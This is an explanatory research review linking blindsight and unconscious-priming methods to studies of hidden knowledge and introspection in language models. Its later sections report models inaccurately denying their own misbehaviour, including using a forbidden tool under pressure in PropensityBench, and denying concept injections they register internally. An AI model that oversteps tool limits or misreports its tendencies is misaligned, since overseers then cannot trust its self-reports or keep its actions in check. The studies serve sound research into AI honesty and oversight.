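Another test for a high criterion is to offer the patient more answers than yes and no. In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) did this with GR, who was blind in the upper right quarter of her visual field. They showed her a triangle, a circle or a square, asked whether she had seen it, and then had her say which it was. In the blind area, she said yes to 7 of 33 figures and named 6 of them correctly. She also correctly named 12 of the 26 she denied seeing. Her yeses and noes did not significantly predict her accuracy there, although they did in the good part of her visual field.

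The researchers repeated the experiment with a four-step scale: not seen, weak glimpse, almost clear image and clear image. GR's ratings now predicted her accuracy in the blind area too. She had apparently been saying yes only to clear images.

The numbers are very small for such a conclusion. Guessing among three figures would give about 9 correct out of 26, and 12 is not reliably better, so it isn't certain that GR had blindsight. Also, 6 out of 7 is a much better rate than 12 out of 26, so with more trials her yeses and noes might have predicted her accuracy well.

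*Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* (Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi, 2016) adds that GR's figures appeared in 11 places and for three different durations, so her denials may have fallen mostly on the hardest trials. Mazzi and colleagues tested another patient, SL, with 320 trials for each visual feature, keeping the place and duration the same throughout. When SL had to say whether she had perceived the feature or guessed, she said she had guessed on 99% of the colour trials, and she was right on 60% of those. When she used the graded scale instead, she beat chance only on trials where she reported at least some experience.

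The two questions differ in content as well as in their number of steps, so this result supports Phillips less strongly than it appears to. Someone who glimpses a patch but not its colour should say "guessed" when asked about the colour and "brief glimpse" when asked to rate the experience. Michel and Lau also point out that SL, when using the scale, was at chance in four of the five tasks although she reported some awareness on more than half of the trials. She may have been aware that something was there but not of what it was.

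### A high criterion for seeing or for saying

Michel and Lau's main evidence is an experiment in which Persaud and colleagues dimmed the targets in G.Y.'s good field until he was no better at telling them apart there than in the blind field. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and only 3% in the blind one. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers in both fields, so general caution is unlikely to explain the difference. But in the blind field, his bets were less closely related to whether he was right.

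Phillips replies that equal scores don't show equal vision. A colour-blind driver can read a traffic light from the lamp's position, and a driver who cannot perceive shapes can read it from the colour, so they do equally well while seeing different things. Likewise, G.Y. may have an odd, degraded experience in the blind field that is enough for the task but that he would not call seeing.

Michel and Lau find this ad hoc unless Phillips can say what else such an experience does. They also question whether a high criterion always means reluctance to speak. Brain cells that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, yet we don't constantly see faint elephants. So there may be a threshold for seeing as well as one for saying yes. Certain illusions support this. For example, extra beeps can make people see extra flashes, and statistical analysis registers this largely as a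 change in criterion, even though people's perception has changed.

If that is right, calculating d′ and c can't settle whether a patient doesn't see the light or sees it but doesn't acknowledge it. In *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, Kim and Chong (2026) mostly side with Phillips. They argue that researchers have overestimated unconscious perception by giving participants too few ways to report partial awareness, though they don't rule out genuine cases.

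For the purposes of detecting knowledge, much of this can stay open. On either view G.Y.'s choices depend on lights that he denies seeing.

### Three kinds of dissociation

A yes-or-no question and a forced choice are relatively easy to compare because both are direct tests. An indirect test is harder to compare with a direct one because its result is usually in different units, such as milliseconds. Most studies that make this comparison use masked priming in healthy people. The experimenter flashes a number or an arrow (the prime) for a few hundredths of a second, then immediately shows another image (the mask) that makes the prime hard to see. The prime can still speed up or slow down people's response to whatever comes next.

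The direct test has to measure knowledge of the same information that produces the effect. *Measuring unconscious cognition* (Schmidt, 2008) gives an example where it did not. In a study by Dehaene and colleagues, people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than five, and were faster when a hidden prime fell on the same side of five. In the direct tests, they judged whether a prime was present, and whether it was a number or a string of letters. Neither test measured whether people could tell if the prime was larger or smaller than five, so poor scores on them are weak evidence that they couldn't.

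Schmidt and Vorberg worked out what each possible pattern of results proves when the tests match. In their analysis, both scores can depend on conscious and unconscious information, which here can mean information the subject can report and information it cannot. The aim is to show that reportable information alone cannot explain the results.

In a *simple dissociation*, performance is at chance on the direct test but not on the indirect test. To infer hidden information from this, one must assume that the direct test would detect any reportable information, however little. Schmidt compares a direct test that fails this assumption to an old barometer whose needle sticks. The pressure can change slightly without moving the needle, so a still needle does not prove that the pressure is constant. Random error alone makes most direct tests somewhat insensitive to small amounts of information.

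In a *sensitivity dissociation*, people may score above chance on the direct test, but the indirect test is more sensitive. According to *Unconscious processing under interocular suppression*, this approach assumes that the direct test is at least as sensitive to reportable information as the indirect one. This assumption is weaker, and a tester can make it more plausible by giving people practice and clear instructions.

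In a *double dissociation*, some change to the experiment raises one score and lowers the other. This shows that something other than reportable information affects at least one of the tests, assuming only that more reportable information never makes either score worse. Suppose reportable information were the only thing affecting the scores, and the direct score went up. Then reportable information must have increased, so the indirect score could not have gone down.

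Vorberg and colleagues found both a simple and a double dissociation using arrows. People pressed a key to show which way a large arrow pointed. A smaller arrow, the prime, flashed just before it. With one set of timings, people could not say which way the prime had pointed, even over more than 3,000 trials each, yet it still affected how quickly they responded to the large arrow. With longer primes and shorter masks, people got worse at identifying the prime as the interval between the arrows grew, then improved again, while the priming effect increased steadily.

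Unconscious processing can therefore be demonstrated with a visible stimulus. Schmidt, Haberkamp and Schmidt (2011), in *Dos and don'ts in response priming research*, call the usual demand for zero sensitivity a fallacy. They describe a brightness illusion experiment with clearly visible stimuli, in which one prime looked brighter than another but affected people's responses as if it were darker.

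Double dissociations are hard to obtain, though, and they show that there are two processes without showing which is unconscious. The proof also assumes that reportable information is a single quantity. If a subject can report two different things and each test relies on a different one, the scores can move in opposite directions even when no knowledge is hidden. This is another reason to match the tests closely.

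### Why a clear priming effect can mean very little

Many studies have drawn too strong a conclusion from a simple dissociation. They found a highly significant priming effect alongside a direct score that did not differ significantly from chance, and concluded that the indirect test picked up information the direct test missed. *Number processing outside awareness?* (Zerweck, Kao and colleagues, 2021) uses babies' birth weights to show why that conclusion doesn't follow.

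Newborn boys are about 100 grams heavier than newborn girls on average. This difference is small compared with how much babies vary (a d′ of about 0.25), so if you guess a baby's sex from its weight, you will be right about 55% of the time. But if you weigh 3,000 boys and 3,000 girls, the difference between the averages is nearly ten times its standard error, so it is clearly real. You still can't guess any one baby's sex more accurately, because each weight carries the same information as before.

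Guessing one baby at a time is like the direct test, and comparing the two averages is like measuring a priming effect over thousands of trials. A significant effect shows that the prime had some influence, but not that the influence carried more information than people could use when asked.

To compare reaction times fairly with the direct test, Zerweck and colleagues convert them into guesses. People respond faster when the prime and the target match, so they treat every response faster than a person's median as a guess of "match" and every slower one as a guess of "mismatch". They count how many guesses are right and calculate d′, just as for the direct test.

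They did this in three experiments on numbers, based on those by Dehaene and his colleagues. They found the familiar priming effect, but the indirect test was never more sensitive than the direct one, and it was less sensitive when the primes were easy to see. The same group had already reanalysed 15 influential studies and found no difference in sensitivity in most of them.

This removes much of the evidence for hidden information in these studies, but it isn't evidence that there was none. Reaction times vary for many reasons unrelated to the prime, and splitting them at the median loses detail, so an indirect test can pick up hidden information and still score below the direct one. *How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* argues that many of the usual procedures are too conservative and would miss unconscious perception if it exists.

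### Picking out the unaware

When a whole group scores above chance on the direct test, looking for priming only in the people who scored at or below chance is misleading, as the psychologist David Shanks has shown.

Suppose 100 people each have a true accuracy of 60% on a direct test with 40 trials. By luck, about 13 of them will get 20 or fewer right. The experimenter calls these 13 unaware and finds that they show as much priming as everyone else. This is because they can identify the primes as well as everyone else and were only unlucky on the test. If they took it again, they would average 60%, an effect called regression to the mean.

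People differ in ability, so those with low scores are usually somewhat worse than average, but not as bad as their scores suggest. Researchers can avoid this error by selecting people on one set of trials and measuring their awareness on another.

The same thing happens if a tester selects questions instead of people. Suppose a language model answers each of 100 questions correctly 60% of the time. If the tester asks each question once, the model will get about 40 wrong. If the tester then asks those 40 again in a new format that makes no difference, the model will get about 24 right. Repeating them in the original format would also produce about 24 right answers, which would show that the new format had not revealed hidden knowledge.

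### A positive result from 2026

Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, repeated Vorberg's experiment with arrows while trying to avoid all these problems. They tested only six people but gave each one 3,360 to 4,032 trials per task over several sessions. They analysed each person's data separately and excluded nobody.

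Every participant practised until they could perfectly identify primes that were easy to see. The researchers mixed in easy trials throughout so that people would not give up. A non-significant score does not prove that someone is performing at chance, so the researchers calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and can provide evidence for chance performance. They kept adding sessions until the evidence was strong, either for or against chance, at most of the intervals between prime and mask.

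Three of the six people showed evidence of chance performance in identifying the prime at one or more short intervals, and a very clear priming effect at the same intervals. When the researchers put both tasks on the same scale, the priming test was also more sensitive for these three. Each of them therefore showed both a simple dissociation and a sensitivity dissociation, with an adequate number of trials. This is good evidence that information can influence a response without being available for report.

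Some of Vorberg's original findings did not hold up. People got better at identifying the primes as the interval grew, and the group was above chance at every interval. The priming effect was much the same in everyone, but people differed greatly in how well they identified the primes, so a group average would have hidden the cases that matter here.

The researchers say the conclusion still depends on the direct test being at least as sensitive as priming to what people consciously see. People responded to the mask at once but had to wait more than half a second before identifying the prime, so a fleeting impression might have faded before the direct test could measure it. However, identification was far more sensitive than priming when the prime came 300 milliseconds before the mask, so the direct test was not poor in general.

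### Setting automatic influence against control

All of these methods treat a test as a measure of one kind of information, but someone who completes CHA as CHAIR may remember the word from a list, or it may just come to mind. The psychologist Larry Jacoby developed process dissociation to separate these two influences within a single task.

People read a list of words and later complete words from their first few letters under two instructions. Under *inclusion*, they should use a word from the list or, failing that, the first word that comes to mind. Under *exclusion*, they must use a word that was *not* on the list. Anyone who remembers reading CHAIR can avoid it, so a person who writes it anyway must have thought of it without remembering that it was on the list.

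Let C be the probability that a person deliberately recalls the word, and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically. Under inclusion, the person writes it if either happens. Under exclusion, the person writes it only if it comes to mind automatically and deliberate recall fails:

inclusion = C + A(1 − C)

exclusion = A(1 − C)

Suppose people write words from the list 60% of the time under inclusion and 30% under exclusion. Subtracting one equation from the other gives C = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Then A = 0.30 / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.43. Some of A is not memory, since people who never saw the list would also sometimes write CHAIR. If they do so 20% of the time, subtracting 0.20 from A leaves only about 0.23 that is due to the list.

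The equations assume that deliberate recall and automatic influence are independent and that each is equally strong under both instructions. The criterion matters here as well, because people may break this assumption by being careful. If, under exclusion, they reject every word that feels vaguely familiar, they might write only 15% of the words from the list. C would then be 0.45 and A would be 0.27, although their memory is no different.

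The same problem affects the exclusion task that G.Y. failed. As Phillips describes it, a striped patch appeared in the upper or lower part of the visual field, and G.Y. had to say where it was *not*. When a high-contrast patch appeared in his blind field, he wrongly chose its actual position 62% of the time. When asked to say where it was, he chose that position 64% of the time. Derrien and colleagues describe his performance in the exclusion task as being at chance, but an error rate of 62% suggests that the patch influenced his answers and that he could not reverse its influence.

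Persaud and Cowey, who ran the experiment, concluded that the information was unconscious, because G.Y. would otherwise have used it to avoid the patch. Phillips offers another explanation. G.Y. may have followed the rule "choose the side with the stronger signal, unless I actually see the patch, in which case choose the other". If his criterion for counting the patch as seen was so high that he reversed his answer on only 2% of trials, the rate at which he chose the patch's side would fall from 64% to 62%, as it did. Phillips also asks why information that can guide a slow, deliberate choice could not also guide the opposite choice.

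Exclusion is more informative when the subject produces listed words less often than people who never saw the list. If somebody denies remembering the list but completes only 5% of such beginnings with a listed word like CHAIR under exclusion, when people who never saw the list do so 20% of the time, they must have some information about which words to avoid. A rate well above 20% would suggest instead that listed words keep coming to mind and the person cannot recognise them as coming from the list.

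## Do forced choices and hints bring out answers a model fails to give?

A language model can give a wrong answer even though it has learned the right one. Two studies from 2026 looked for such knowledge with forced choices, and one also used hints. The first study was about words that models had failed to name, and the second was about how models would behave in various situations. In both, models did better when they had to choose between options, but for different reasons.

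### Words that models recognise but fail to name

*Knowing Without Naming* tested six models (four Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3.1) on 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese. The researchers removed proper nouns and definitions that gave the answer away, and they used a model to reword the rest so that the prompts would not match dictionary entries word for word. They compiled a list of acceptable answers for each definition so that a good synonym would not count as a failure.

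A model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may miss a word once and produce it the next time. The researchers therefore counted a failure only if no acceptable answer appeared in 21 attempts, one in which the model always took the most probable token and 20 in which it sampled at random. Even this does not prove that the model can never produce the word, because a word that comes up in 10% of random attempts will still be absent from all 20 about 12% of the time. By this standard, the models failed on 15–29% of the English definitions and 57–72% of the Chinese ones, which were harder.

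Each model then saw the definitions again, with four words to choose from. One of the three wrong words usually looked like the right one, another had a similar definition, and the third was a random word of similar length and frequency. The researchers asked each question four times, with the right word in a different position each time. They counted the word as recognised if the model chose it three or four times, as unrecognised if the model chose it once or never, and as neither if the model chose it twice. Among the English words that the models had failed to name, they recognised 11.2 for every one they did not recognise. Among the Chinese words, the ratio was 4.9 to 1.

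The clearest case is the definition that Qwen2.5-72B answered with "isolationism" 21 times. The right answer was "unilateralism", which the model chose every time when given four options. When told that the word began with "u", it produced the word in all 20 attempts. It never did so in 20 new attempts without the hint, or in 20 with a wrong letter. Yet when the researchers told the model that "isolationism" was wrong and gave it the option of saying that it knew the word but could not retrieve it, it replied that it did not know the word. That denial was false, but it concerned a word the model can produce with help rather than one it was using.

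The researchers gave the first-letter hint for all the failures they had classified as recognised or unrecognised. They compared the results with a matched retry of 20 new attempts at the same prompt without the hint. The retry allows for regression to the mean, since some of the failures were just bad luck. In English, the right word appeared at least once for 11.2% of failures in the matched retry and 61.6% with the hint. In Chinese, where the hint was the first character, the rates were 4.5% and 34.3%. The hint helped every model in both languages.

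Counting a word as a success if it appears at least once in 20 attempts can make a modest effect look large. If all the English words were equally hard, the hint would only have to raise the chance of a right answer on each attempt from about 0.6% to 4.7% to produce these figures. Difficulty varies, and for some words, like "unilateralism", the hint worked every time. But the 50-point increase does not mean that a model with the hint usually gives the right answer.

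### Could the model be working out the answer?

A model can pass a four-option test without having learned the word, by ruling out options that don't fit the definition. To measure this, the researchers replaced the right word with a decoy, a real word that fitted the definition fairly well but was not an acceptable answer. The four models tested consistently chose the decoy in 27.6–41.2% of cases. When the right word was restored, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy.

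The decoy rate can be used to correct the ratio. Suppose a model recognises 100 of the words it failed to name and does not recognise 10. If it can pass the test by inference for a third of the words it doesn't know, those 10 are the other two thirds. The model therefore doesn't know 15 words in all, and 5 of them were counted among the 100 it recognised. The true ratio is then 95 to 15, or about 6 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The researchers' own correction for these four models lowers the ratio from 10.0 to 6.0 in English and from 4.3 to 2.7 in Chinese.

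Even this correction may be too small. The right word fits the definition better than the decoy does, so a model that only compared definitions with options would choose the right word more often.

The ratio also depends heavily on how hard the test is. When the researchers replaced all three wrong options with words whose definitions were as close as possible, the ratio for all six models fell to 5.7 in English and 3.2 in Chinese. Requiring the model to define the word correctly as well, which they checked for four models, lowered the ratio to 3.9 in English and 1.7 in Chinese. Their strictest count treated a word as unrecognised if it failed either test or gave an unclear result. On that count, recognised words still outnumbered unrecognised ones by 1.7 to 1 in English, but were in the minority in Chinese. The two sets of definitions came from different kinds of dictionary and differed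 in difficulty, so the ratios for the two languages are not directly comparable.

The hint test is stronger evidence because it has no options to rule out, though a model might still use the hint to search for any word that fits both the definition and the letter. A wrong letter lowered production to 4.8% in English and 1.3% in Chinese, below the matched retry in both languages. This shows that the improvement depends on the content of the hint. But it is weak evidence about how the model finds the word, since any model that follows the hint will avoid words that start with another letter.

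The researchers also gave the first letters of other words, to separate retrieval from search. The first letter of an invented word almost never led a model to produce that word. The first letter of an English decoy brought out the decoy in 14–21% of cases, while the right word's first letter brought out the right word in 53–73% of cases with the same definitions. Part of the gap arises because decoys fit the definitions less well. Among English decoys and right words that fitted equally well, the hint still brought out the right word 62% of the time and the decoy 33%. This suggests that the model had some specific link between the definition and the right word, but the comparison used only 44 definitions. In Chinese, the two rates were almost equal.

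Another control shows that a forced choice alone can be misleading. The researchers gave four models 300 questions about world capitals, chemical elements and the products of two-digit numbers. When given options, three of the models chose most of the correct answers they had failed to produce, including products. Products have to be calculated rather than recalled, and a rough estimate may be enough to pick the right one from four options. The same kind of hint brought out only 2.0% of the answers that the models had recognised, compared with 1.3% for a wrong hint.

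The recognition test may also miss words that a model can produce with a hint. In English, the hint brought out 63% of the words recognised from four options, but also 49% of the unrecognised ones.

### Failed access, not concealment

The models were probably not hiding these words. The evidence better fits a failure to retrieve them. The models had no secret to protect, and they gave a wrong word when they could have declined to answer. A model concealing the right word should have avoided it among the four options, but these models chose it. Asking them to reason step by step, without any hint, also recovered many of the missing words in English and a few in Chinese.

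More capable models have the same difficulty. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and asked it to continue the sentence or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models of 2025, passed this test on 95–98% of the facts. But when asked ordinary questions without a chance to reason first, they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts.

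The scoring exaggerates this gap. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model answered all four ordinary questions correctly. A model with an independent 90% chance of succeeding on each test and question would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. The chances are probably not independent, so the true distortion should be smaller.

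Comparing question formats gives more convincing evidence. If an article says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, one can ask where Oasis first played or which band first played there. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the text and 74% when it reversed the order. Yet reversed questions were no harder than the others when models chose from several answers. So the models had learned the connection in both directions but had more trouble producing answers to reversed questions. Concealment would not explain why the order of the original sentence matters.

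The models also had more trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read articles and recalled 63% of those it had stored. For the most-read articles, it had stored 99.5% and recalled 85% of those. Letting models reason before answering helped most with facts they had stored. Models designed to reason recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall, but only 5–20% of the facts they had apparently not stored.

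Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, found a similar weakness when they asked three models who had written academic papers. By a measure that gives credit for partly correct lists, more than 98% of the answers were wrong for rarely cited papers and less than 37% for highly cited ones. From a multiple-choice test, they concluded that the models had mostly learned the names but had trouble retrieving them. But an author's name can suggest a country or a field, so this conclusion depends on how plausible the wrong options were.

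### Can a model tell when it nearly knows a word?

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can usually say so. *Knowing Without Naming* tested whether models can too. They could reply with the word, "TOT" (tip of the tongue) if they felt they knew it but could not retrieve it, or "DK" if they did not know it.

At first, the researchers asked this in a new conversation. But a definition can lead the model to the wrong word, and it may then answer about that word instead. For example, a model that could produce "adventure" guessed that the word began with "E", because it was answering about "escapade". So the researchers asked again immediately after telling the model that its answer was wrong.

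The models differed widely in how readily they said "TOT". In new conversations, Gemma 3 27B said it for 4 of the 1,503 English definitions, Llama 3.1 70B for 10 and Mistral 7B for 1,468. But when the researchers asked Llama 3.1 70B just after a wrong answer, it said "TOT" for 78% of the words it had recognised but failed to name. In signal detection terms, the criterion for claiming to know a word varies greatly with the model and how the question is asked.

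But these reports were almost unrelated to whether the model had recognised the word. When the researchers asked just after a wrong answer, the odds of a "TOT" were only 1.06 times as high for recognised words as for unrecognised ones. At that ratio, a model that says "TOT" for 78% of recognised words would also say it for about 77% of unrecognised ones. The uncertainty is fairly wide, and the second figure could be as low as 70%. The hint also helped the models produce many unrecognised words, so the two groups differ less in what the models know than their names suggest. Even so, whether a model says it knows a word is a poor guide to whether it would recognise it.

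### Asking models to predict their own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* used a forced choice to study a different kind of knowledge, a model's knowledge of its own behaviour. The researchers gave nine behavioural tests to nine models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning. In one test, the model answers exam questions and the user then insists that another answer is right. The researchers recorded how often the model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject.

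They then described the situation to the model, asked in how many of 100 such cases it would change its answer, and compared its predictions with its behaviour across all the subjects. A correlation (r) of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean no relation. If a model gave the same prediction every time, they scored its correlation as 0.

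The correlation for these direct reports averaged 0.04 across all the tests and models. One reason is that models often denied they would misbehave. In a test called PropensityBench, the model works on a task under increasing pressure and can use a tool it has been told not to use. All the models predicted they would never use it. On average, their predictions were 42 percentage points below the true rate.

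The researchers also gave the models two situations at a time and asked in which they were more likely to take the action. This raised the average correlation to 0.22 and the correlation on PropensityBench from 0 to 0.21. A high criterion would explain the difference, because a model that is very reluctant to admit to misconduct will answer "0%" for both situations but can still pick the one where misconduct is more likely.

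A forced choice removes this reluctance only if the options are about equally flattering, because otherwise a model can pick the more flattering one. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested this with personality questionnaires. They had nine models play people with known personalities, and told them either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress shifted the answers a lot when the models rated one statement at a time, but much less when they compared two equally flattering statements. The answers to those comparisons also still largely reflected the personalities the models were playing. In *Strangers to Themselves*, both options usually involve the same kind of misconduct, which helps, although one situation can still sound worse than the other.

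The researchers conclude that the forced choice helps mainly where direct questions lead to flat denial. Their results on the individual tests support this less clearly. On a test of how many exam questions the model would get right, where there is nothing shameful to deny, the correlation still rose from 0.06 to 0.29 with the forced choice. The researchers acknowledge that comparing two situations may simply be easier than estimating a percentage.

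### Whose behaviour do the answers describe?

A correct prediction does not show that a model has private knowledge of itself. If you predict that you will sleep badly on a night flight, you will probably be right, but so would anyone else who predicted it. To find out whether general knowledge could explain the models' answers, the researchers asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

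When models were given only a description of the situation, their answers about AI agents in general had a correlation of 0.16 with their own behaviour, compared with 0.04 for their answers about themselves. When they saw the exact test questions, the correlations were 0.28 for answers about AI agents in general and 0.24 for answers about themselves. The average of what the other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than either, with a correlation of 0.35.

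The researchers also compared each model's predictions about itself with every model's behaviour. If a model had private access to its own tendencies, its predictions should match its own behaviour best. When the models could see the exact questions, their predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The other ways of asking gave similar results.

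These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to each model for its answers about itself to reflect. The models differed little on the exam questions, where they mostly struggled with the same subjects. On PropensityBench, however, more than half of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, and the models' answers about themselves did not reflect it.

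Asking models about themselves mainly lowered their answers. On tests of harmful behaviour, models predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In an experiment that varied only the wording, 72% of predictions about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the question was about a typical AI assistant. Some replies suggest this is because a model asked what it would do may state a rule, such as "I would not", whereas a model asked about AI assistants estimates how often something happens. Such denials are close to a stock phrase, and models also gave them on PropensityBench when the question named a different model.

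Models may still know their own tendencies and suppress them. The researchers tested this with a method from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave the model a list of actions and asked only how many it would take, then repeated the question with the sensitive action removed. The difference between the two counts predicts how often the model would take that action, without the model having to admit to it. Across six smaller models and four tests, these predictions had an average correlation of 0.00 with behaviour. A prompt with slang and a reassurance that models do this all the time got useful predictions from one model on PropensityBench, but not from others.

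The forced choice probably brought out what models have learned about AI systems in general, which their denials had hidden. A model can pick the more tempting situation without knowing anything about itself, just as it can pick a word by comparing the options with the definition. The researchers also checked what the predictions added after accounting for the other models' average behaviour. Direct reports added nothing detectable. Predictions made when the model could see the exact questions added a little, with a correlation of 0.12, but this could still come from reading the questions well.

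A forced choice could test for self-knowledge more directly if it used pairs of situations that the model ranks in the opposite order to most other models. General knowledge of AI systems would then lead to the wrong choice, so a model that chose correctly more than half the time would have to be using information specific to itself.

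## Do models register changes to their own processing that they deny?

Nobody has a full list of what a language model learned in training, so the tests described so far needed many controls just to show that a model knew a word. Blindsight researchers have an easier job because they decide when a light appears and how bright it is, and they include trials with no light. Concept injection gives researchers similar control over a model. They add the activations that represent a concept to the model's processing, then ask the model whether it notices anything.

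### Injecting a concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) developed the method on Anthropic's Claude models. To represent "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations at one layer just after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers called a concept vector. Adding it to the activations while the model writes makes the model likely to bring up bread, and multiplying the vector by a larger number first makes the injection stronger.

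Researchers tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half the trials. They then ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 said yes and named the right concept on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the publicly released Claude models made no false claims of detection in 100 trials.

If the model says "bread" after an injection of bread, that proves little, because the vector itself makes the word more likely. The "yes" is more informative, because a vector for bread does not obviously make that answer more likely. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, and the model did not say "yes" more often.

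Because the injection continued while the model replied, the model could have noticed its own odd wording, much as D.B. might have picked up stray light. Lindsey thinks this unlikely because the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. A bigger limitation is that replies alone cannot explain the failures. When the model said no, it may have registered nothing or registered the change and denied it.

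### Injection into an earlier turn

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Latent Introspection*. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model with public weights, so they could examine every layer. Their method relies on the model's record of earlier text. For each token, the program stores some of the numbers it has computed, and attention uses them later.

The researchers wrote the whole conversation in advance. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first message and a fixed reply, then removed it, so that its effects remained only in the stored record. In a second message, they asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They began the answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The text is identical with and without an injection,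 so any difference in that probability must come from the stored record.

The model almost always answered no. Averaged over nine concepts, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The replies alone would suggest that the model had not registered the change.

The researchers then used the logit lens, which translates the activations at a middle layer into the words the model would produce from them. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48, came close to 100% between layers 58 and 62, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

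Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found something similar in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. An injection lowered this ratio for ordinary questions whose answer is no, so the signal was not a general bias towards yes.

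The last layers normally finish the computation, so a "yes" at layer 60 is more like a draft than a settled answer that the model withholds. But it means that traces of the injection reach the layers that prepare the reply.

### More than a looser criterion

The denial also depended on what else was in the prompt. Pearson-Vogel's team added a background text to the first message that explained how information from earlier positions can reach later ones, rejected the view that models cannot introspect, and quoted the summary of Lindsey's paper. With this text, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%.

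Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.13 without the background text and 2.15 with it. A looser criterion alone would not produce this increase. At a d′ of 0.13, a model that says yes to 39.9% of injections should also say yes on about 35% of trials without an injection. If the spreads were unequal, a looser criterion could explain the increase, but only if the evidence varied about five times less with an injection than without one. That is unlikely, because injecting nine different concepts should make the evidence vary more.

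Both d′ values are rough, though. The percentages are averages of the probabilities the model gave to "yes", not counts of its answers. If the model were almost certain to say yes for four concepts and almost certain to say no for the other five, the average would be about the same, but a d′ of 2.15 wouldn't describe any of the nine. Rounding alone also means the lower value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.27.

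Filler text of the same length as the background text had little effect with this question. This suggests that the background text did not work mainly by making the first message longer, which made the injection cover more tokens.

Other wordings worked without any explanation. When the researchers asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model's accuracy was 68% with no background text and 84% with meaningless filler. Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers, so chance is 50%. However, a model could answer that question from the concept's lingering effect without registering that anybody had added the concept.

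The background text had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B. Accuracy fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model said yes on 97% of the trials without an injection. These figures imply that it said yes on about 73% of the trials with an injection, a lower rate than on those without one. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% with the same text, but other texts helped it about as much. A prompt that brings out a denied signal in one model may therefore make another model's answers less accurate.

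### A general push towards yes

An injection might make the model more inclined to say yes to any question. Pearson-Vogel's team checked this with questions that have clear answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is weaker evidence against a general bias toward "yes" than it seems, because a probability of one in a million can increase a hundredfold and still be only 0.01%.

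Ambiguous questions are a better control. An injection that raises the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9% multiplies the odds by about 80. The same increase in odds would raise a probability of 50% to about 99%. But on ambiguous questions, such as whether a calzone is a pizza, the probability of "yes" changed by at most 8 percentage points on average.

Answers to four questions about things the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. With some of the background texts, they shifted more than answers to the question about injections did. An injection therefore does seem to change answers that the model is unsure of. With the text about introspection, however, answers to the question about injections shifted by 39.1 points, more than those to any group of control questions. Random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors raised "yes"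 by an average of only 0.24 points across 16 prompts, compared with 21.1 points for real concepts.

In a smaller model, a general push toward "yes" fully explains the yes-or-no answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and measured the raw scores from which the model calculates its probabilities. These scores show a push even when the probability is close to zero. The strongest injection at the earliest layer raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 for a question about an injection and by 3.22 for a factual question whose answer is no. The two increases were almost perfectly correlated across 40 combinations of layer and strength (r = 0.999).

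The same model did well on two forced-choice tasks, where a push towards answering "yes" doesn't help. Hahami and colleagues showed it ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which one. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It could also say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

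This is probably the closest match to D.B.'s reaching. Without an injection, the score of "no" was 3.96 higher than that of "yes", so the model still leaned towards denial even when an injection shifted the scores by 3.19 towards "yes". But the forced choices worked only for injections in the first few layers, where the activations are still close to the words, and the model may just have picked the sentence that looked odd. The tests also differed in more than their instructions, because the forced choice let the model compare ten sentences, while the yes-or-no question was about a single sentence.

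### Detecting that something happened without knowing what

Pearson-Vogel's team also tested whether the model could identify the concept. They gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts in shuffled order, plus the option "no injection", and asked for a number. They ignored the probability of "no injection" and compared the probabilities of the nine concepts, which made the test a forced choice. They took their main readings at layer 62, just before the signal faded.

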